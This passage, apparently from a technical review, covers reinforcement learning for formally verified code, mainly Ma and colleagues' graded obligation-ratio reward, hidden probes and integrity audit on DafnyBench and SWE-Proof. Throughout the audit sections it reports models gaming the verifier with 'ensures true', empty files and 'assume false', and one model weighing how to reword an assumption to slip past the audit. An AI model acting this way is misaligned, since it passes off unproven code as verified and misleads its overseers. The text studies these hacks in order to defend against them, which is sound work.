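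The experiment also bears on whether reinforcement learning only sharpens existing skills. Many of the untrained model's programs attempted simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. Over a quarter of these compared each new solution with the best one so far instead of the current one, which largely prevents such escapes. After training, nearly all valid programs used a working version of the method. The best of about 192,000 programs sampled from the untrained model still had a gap of 24 per cent. Training therefore produced programs that extensive sampling did not find, though perhaps by combining pieces the model could already write.

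There was no SFT baseline. General coding ability hardly changed: the HumanEval score fell from 82.3 to 80.9 per cent and the MBPP score from 74.8 to 74.4. The method also worked on job-shop scheduling, where 99.3 per cent of answers were valid, but only after new training on that problem, so the result doesn't show that the trained model's skill transfers.

### When each reward makes sense

One can estimate whether partial credit is needed by sampling groups of attempts from the starting model before training. If most groups contain both passes and failures, a binary reward already gives a useful signal, and extra levels mainly add ways to earn credit without succeeding. If most groups contain only failures, the options are partial credit, easier tasks and more SFT. The need for partial credit can change during training, which is a reason to gradually reduce the credit for lower levels as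 full passes become common.

Partial credit also has to reward progress towards a correct program. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a Python program 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without a crash and 0.6 for printing anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. A program that prints one fixed word earns at least 0.6, while a correct algorithm that crashes just before printing its answer earns 0.2. On a hard task, this reward would favour the program further from a solution.

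The final check also matters, because a model can exploit a weak test or a lenient judge even when the reward is binary. None of the four main studies compares binary and layered rewards by starting from the same untrained model and keeping everything else equal, as an October 2026 study did for verified code.

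## Scoring a program by the proof obligations it discharges, October 2026

In October 2026 Ma and colleagues trained the same model on verified code with two rewards, one binary and one that measured how much of the proof was complete. On tasks that required both code and proof, the model verified 71.0 per cent of held-out programs after training with the binary reward and 93.5 per cent with the graded one.

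### Two tasks and an episode of up to 20 turns

Both tasks start from a verified program and keep its specification fixed. In annotation repair, the model writes only the proof annotations, such as the three `invariant` lines of `Max`. In code generation, it writes the whole body.

The tasks come from two benchmarks. DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, supplied 782 repair tasks and 750 code generation tasks. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) turned 500 bug reports from Python projects into verification tasks. Its verifier is Nagini, a tool for Python code with type annotations. A typical specification has 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof.

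The model has up to 20 turns per task. In each turn it can run the verifier and read the error messages, run the program on an input, check whether it has broken a rule, or submit a program. In code generation it can also get help with the proof from a second model. It can submit repeatedly within the turn limit, and only the best submission counts. Training uses GRPO, which compares eight episodes per task for the largest model (35 billion parameters) and four for the smaller ones.

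### The obligation ratio

When a proof fails, the verifier lists the obligations it could not establish. Ma and colleagues sort these failures into five categories and weight them differently in the two tasks:

| Category | What the verifier has to establish | Weight, code generation | Weight, annotation repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postconditions | The promised results hold on return | 1.00 | 0.50 |
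| Preconditions | Each call meets the called method's conditions | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Safety | For example, array indexes stay within bounds | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Loop invariants | They hold at the start and after every pass | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Termination | Loops and recursive calls come to an end | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Let $N_c$ be the number of obligations in category $c$ that the task requires, and $e_c$ the number of failures in that category. The share discharged is

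$$r_c=\frac{\max(0,\,N_c-e_c)}{N_c},$$

and the obligation ratio is the weighted average over $C$, the set of categories that the task contains, whose weights add up to $W$:

$$\Omega=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{c\in C} w_c\,r_c.$$

Suppose that a code generation task requires three postconditions and two safety checks, and nothing else. A program that meets two of the postconditions and both safety checks gets

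$$\Omega=\frac{1.0\times\tfrac23+0.5\times1}{1.0+0.5}\approx0.78.$$

A program that does not compile gets 0. Without this rule it would get 1, because the verifier never reaches the program's proof obligations and so reports no failures.

The task determines the counts $N_c$, which are fixed before the episode begins. If they came from the submitted program, the model could inflate its pass rate by adding trivial invariants. For example, if a program fails one of its two invariants, the model could add eight copies of `invariant true` and raise the share that pass from 1/2 to 9/10.

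The ratio can still rank programs wrongly. In one logged episode, the task was to find two numbers in an unsorted array that add up to a target. The model first tried a method that works only on sorted arrays, and its ratio was 1.0. It then wrote a correct search without invariants, and its ratio fell to 0.67. This apparently happens because Dafny assumes a loop's invariants when it checks the code that follows, even if it could not prove them. The wrong program's invariants were false, but the postconditions followed from them. The failed invariants did not lower the ratio because the counts for code generation come from the specification with the body removed, which has no loops. In a group without a full proof, GRPO would favour the wrong program over the correct one.

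### Hidden probes

Annotation repair has a second source of partial credit. The benchmark contains a reference proof for every repair task, so the system can test whether the model's annotations establish the same intermediate facts. The model never sees these tests. For `Max`, one reference invariant is that no element before position `i` exceeds `m`. The system inserts this as an assertion at the top of the loop and has Dafny try to prove it from the model's invariants. If the model wrote only `invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length`, the proof fails.

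Inserting the probe as another invariant would not work, because Dafny may assume an invariant at the start of a loop iteration when it checks that the iteration preserves it, so the probe would be used in its own proof. Ma and colleagues tested probes as invariants and as assertions on programs with deliberately empty annotations. Most probes passed when inserted as invariants, but only about a third of that number passed when inserted as assertions.

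They also dropped every probe that Dafny could prove without annotations. This removed about two thirds of the probes and left most DafnyBench repair tasks with none, so the probes matter mainly on harder tasks. They did not train a model without probes, so the probes' effect on the results is unknown.

### Why the audit outranks the verifier

The obligation ratio is one part of the score of a submission:

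$$s=\Omega-A-3U+2V.$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the submission changes the specification, and $U$ is 1 if it contains a construct that bypasses the proof, such as `assume false`. An integrity audit checks for both. $V$ is 1 if the program verifies and passes the audit. Each term is 0 otherwise.

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| The program verifies and passes the audit | 2 to 3 |
| An honest attempt proves only part of the program | 0 to 1 |
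| The submission changes the specification | −1 to 0 |
| The model never submits | −1.5 |
| The submission bypasses the proof | −2 or less |

An honest full proof always scores 3 in code generation, but in annotation repair it can score slightly less if it uses a different approach from the reference and misses some of the probes.

Suppose the model replaces both postconditions of `Max` with `ensures true`, which Dafny always accepts. If the score depended only on the verifier, this submission would score 3, the same as a real solution. Withholding the bonus of 2 would not be enough, because the submission would still score 1, the most an honest partial proof can earn. The audit therefore withholds the bonus and subtracts another point, bringing the score to 0. If the other seven episodes in the group are honest attempts that score 0.5, the altered program has an advantage of +2.65 at a score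 of either 3 or 1, and −2.65 at a score of 0.

In one of the logged cases, the model submitted an almost empty file, and Dafny reported success because there was nothing to prove. The audit lowered the score to −0.6, and on the next turn the model restored the program and found a genuine proof.

Another task had an impossible specification. It required a method to return a whole number whose square lies between `x` and `y` whenever they differ by more than 2, but no such number exists for 4 and 8. The model worked this out and wrote `assume false`. Dafny accepted the program, but the audit gave it −3. On the next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check. The audit can easily compare specifications because the original is known, but its search for bypasses is weaker because it covers only the constructs on a list.

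Before training, the models failed the audit in 10 to 45 per cent of their DafnyBench submissions, depending on model size. By the end of training, the 35B model rarely failed it. Such checks also matter in evaluation. *DafnyPro* (2026), which describes another system for writing Dafny annotations, reports that "cheating" had inflated some earlier results.

The large penalties made it harder to train a critic. When Ma and colleagues used a critic instead of GRPO's group comparison, the training reward rose but the held-out verification rate fell. They think the critic learned to predict the penalties rather than the obligation ratio.

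The audit can't prevent specification hacking when the original specification is weak. For example, a program that returns 0 for Tan's Cowbell Packing task would score 3 here too. This could affect the DafnyBench results considerably, because most of that benchmark's specifications failed Zeng and colleagues' equivalence check.

### The frozen proof specialist

Because the main model was weak at proofs, Ma and colleagues first trained a model to repair annotations, then froze it and used it to help with code generation. Whenever the main model submits a program, the frozen model replaces the annotations with its own. The system scores both versions and keeps the higher score, so a bad suggestion can't lower the result.

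In one episode, the main model wrote a selection sort, which repeatedly moves the smallest remaining element to the output. Dafny could not prove that the output stayed sorted. The specialist added an invariant stating that no element already placed exceeds any element not yet placed, and the program verified. In the run without a specialist, the model made five submissions for the same task, and none verified.

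In 1,589 held-out DafnyBench episodes, the main model's own programs verified 61.9 per cent of the time, and the specialist raised this to 72.3 per cent. Complete training runs with and without a specialist differed less. The best 35B checkpoint reached 93.5 per cent with a specialist and 88.7 per cent without, a difference of six programs out of 124. At 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the specialist made almost no difference.

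### Graded reward, binary reward and SFT

The table gives the percentage of held-out DafnyBench tasks on which the 35B model's final program passed both the verifier and the audit.

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| SFT on reference solutions | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Binary reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Graded reward | 76.7 | 93.5 |

The graded reward beat the binary one by two programs out of 129 in annotation repair and by 28 out of 124 in code generation. The second gap is much too large to come from the choice of test programs, though each reward seems to have had only one run per task.

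The two runs used the same environment, settings, and numbers of steps and episodes. The binary run had its own specialist, also trained with a binary reward. That specialist was nearly as good as the other run's (75.2 against 76.7 per cent in annotation repair), so it can't explain the 22.5-point gap. But the binary reward gives 0 both to a program that fails without altering the specification and to one that alters it, whereas the graded reward separates them. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the partial credit and the penalties.

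Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every episode fails, since the model learns nothing from a binary reward there. This is plausible for code generation, but the untrained model solved about two thirds of the tasks in both settings, and in annotation repair the binary reward did almost as well. Perhaps the unsolved repair tasks needed proofs that the model could not find under either reward. The explanation would be easier to test where successes are rare, for example with the 1.7B model, which started at 13.9 per cent in code generation, but Ma and colleagues tried the binary reward only at 35B.

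The SFT result is harder to interpret. SFT trained the model on finished solutions, each in a single reply, but the test allowed up to 20 turns with tool calls and error messages. SFT may have damaged the model's tool use more than its knowledge of Dafny, which would explain why it scored below the untrained model. A single-reply test could have shown whether this happened. A better baseline would be SFT on the model's own successful episodes, which the untrained model could probably have produced for most training tasks. Each reinforcement learning step on DafnyBench took about an hour on 32 GPUs, and the main runs had at least 110 steps, which comes to more than 3,500 GPU-hours.

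Reinforcement learning taught the model to recover from failure, which Tan's model had hardly learned to do. Early in the code generation run on DafnyBench, 38.2 per cent of the held-out episodes with a failed first submission ended in a verified program, and late in the run 53.7 per cent did.

Each trained model's score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the same held-out tasks used to report the score. Ma and colleagues evaluated the model every five steps, so a run of 110 to 185 steps gave them 22 to 37 scores to choose from, while the untrained model had only one. With 129 tasks, a score near 75 per cent has a standard error of about four points, so some of the 9.3-point gain in annotation repair may come from picking the best checkpoint. The 27.4-point gain in code generation is too large to explain this way, and the comparison between rewards is less affected because the same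 rule applied to both.

The smaller models gained 12 to 25 points in annotation repair and 8 to 13 in code generation. The 4B, 8B and 14B models all finished between 50 and 54 per cent on both tasks. They often found correct invariants but ran out of turns before completing the proof.

### Bug reports as verification tasks

Each SWE-Proof task pairs a real bug report with a small program that models the relevant part of the project. Ma, Mikek and colleagues built the tasks by having language models write a formal specification of the corrected behaviour and axioms, which are assumed facts about functions that the fix leaves unchanged. The corrected version must verify against the specification, and the faulty version must fail. A proof covers only the small program, so the researchers used tests with random inputs and audits by language models to check whether it corresponds to the project's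 own code.

After training on these tasks, the 35B model's verification rate rose from 3.1 to 68.8 per cent in annotation repair and from 56.3 to 100 per cent in code generation, or to 87.5 per cent without the specialist. Ma and colleagues call the rise from 3.1 per cent their clearest evidence that partial credit helps when almost nothing verifies. But partial credit was not sufficient, since no smaller model exceeded 3.4 per cent in annotation repair. There was also no run with binary rewards on SWE-Proof for comparison.

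The perfect score also needs some caution, because the code generation test may have been smaller than the 109 tasks the paper reports. No whole number of successes out of 109 gives 56.3 or 87.5 per cent, but 18 and 28 out of 32 do. If the test did use 32 tasks, a model that succeeds 91 per cent of the time would still get a perfect score about once in 20 tests.

Some of the tasks are also easier than their origin suggests. Of the 500 reference programs, 243 need no proof annotations. One held-out task comes from a bug in Django, a web framework, that caused unnecessary database work when a developer renamed a model without changing its table. The specification requires an empty list of database operations if the table name stays the same, and a non-empty list otherwise. A function of a few lines can satisfy it, whereas fixing the original bug means finding the right place in Django's code.

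### Three unfamiliar suites

Ma and colleagues then tested the 35B checkpoints, without further training, on versions of HumanEval for the verifiers Dafny, Verus and Nagini. They used the checkpoint trained on DafnyBench for the Dafny and Verus tests, and the one trained on SWE-Proof for the Nagini tests. Verus checks programs in Rust, and neither Verus nor Rust appeared in the training.

| Suite | Repair, untrained | Repair, trained | Code generation, untrained | Code generation, trained |
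|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-Dafny | 54.5 | 70.0 | 67.9 | 92.4 |
| HumanEval-Nagini | 23.1 | 36.4 | 40.7 | 54.4 |
| HumanEval-Verus | 9.5 | 13.1 | 17.2 | 36.6 |

These results avoid the problem with checkpoint selection, because the choice of checkpoint depended on other tasks. The gains on HumanEval-Dafny and in Verus code generation are statistically significant. The Nagini gains are borderline, and the gain in Verus repair is only three programs out of 84.

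After training, the model solved 34 of 93 Verus code generation tasks, up from 16, which is surprising because it mostly failed to interact properly with the environment. It wrote nothing the environment could execute in 70.4 per cent of its turns, compared with 51.0 per cent before training, and it used up all its turns in 91 per cent of episodes. Some of what it had learned about writing verifiable code still seems to have carried over.

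A smaller part of the gains on the other suites comes from submitting something at all. The untrained model ended between 2 and 13 per cent of its episodes without a submission, depending on the suite and task, and the trained model never did. The SFT and binary models were not tested on these suites, so the results show that the skills transferred to some extent, but not that they transferred better than skills learned through SFT would have.

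### From a proof to a repository patch

In the last experiment, the model had to fix the bug itself. It received the bug report, the formal specification and a copy of the faulty project, and had to submit a verified Nagini program together with a patch. The patch's score was the share of the bug's failing tests it fixed, minus the share of other tests it broke, plus 3 for a complete fix. The model could not see these tests.

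With the specialist, the share of bugs fixed in the 109 held-out tasks rose fairly steadily from 59.6 to 72.5 per cent. Without the specialist, it started at 62.4 per cent, peaked at 68.8 and ended at 63.3, with no clear trend. Since the project's tests were part of the reward, the model could have learned to fix bugs from them alone. A run without the proof requirement would show whether writing proofs helped.

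Ma, Mikek and colleagues had measured these effects separately for Claude Opus 4.8, without training it. The model fixed 85.0 per cent of the 500 bugs unaided. With the correct Nagini specification and access to the verifier, it fixed 96.2 per cent, or 95.0 per cent when its program also had to pass verification. The specification reveals which functions need changing, but that information alone raised the score only to 88.2 per cent.

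When Opus 4.8 had to write its own specification, it fixed 85.6 per cent of the bugs, hardly more than it fixed without one. In a separate test, only 46.0 per cent of its Nagini specifications passed an audit, and most of those that failed covered just part of the behaviour that the bug report required. The reinforcement learning experiments always supply the specification, so they don't train models to write one, which is the step that limits Opus 4.8. They only train models to work from a given specification, which Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, already does well.

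The tests that decide whether a bug counts as fixed are incomplete. When language models searched for inputs on which Opus 4.8's unaided patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes, the share of bugs with an acceptable patch fell from 85.0 to 58.2 per cent. Nearly a third of the patches that passed the tests failed this audit, though some of the differences may be harmless.

### Comparison with frontier models

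Ma and colleagues ran two Claude models on the same held-out tasks:

| Model | DafnyBench, repair | DafnyBench, code generation | SWE-Proof, code generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 35B model | 76.7 | 93.5 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7 | 92.7 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4 | 97.6 | 97.3 |

In code generation, the trained model scores close to both comparison models, though its scores include the specialist's help. Without that help, it scores below Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks. In annotation repair, it trails by 14 and 19 points.

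All three models score higher on code generation than on annotation repair in DafnyBench, although code generation should be harder because it includes writing the proof. This is probably because a model writing its own code can choose code that is easy to prove, while in annotation repair it has to prove whatever the original programmer wrote. Weak specifications make it even easier to find code that is simple to prove.

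Breen and colleagues found that code chosen this way can be inefficient. Their AxDafny system verified solutions to 75 of 100 easy programming-contest problems, but only 32 passed the contest's own tests after translation into Python. The other 43 ran out of time or memory, because the specifications did not cover efficiency. The translation also slowed the programs down, so the models' choice of algorithm is only part of the cause.

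Breen and colleagues tested annotation repair on all 782 DafnyBench programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 92.7 per cent of them and GPT-5.5 verified 88.9 per cent when given up to 20 attempts and the verifier's error messages. With a single attempt, they verified 68.5 and 54.6 per cent respectively. Scores on this benchmark therefore depend heavily on the number of attempts, and a comparison is fair only if every model gets the same number.

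Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but there seem to be no published scores for them on DafnyBench or SWE-Proof. Other results suggest these models would do well. On 29 October 2026, Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of formally verified mathematical proofs, listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 100 per cent. The same month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. New tests of program verification should become easier to build. Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) announced an open-source version of the tool behind SWE-Proof, which turns existing test suites into verification tasks.
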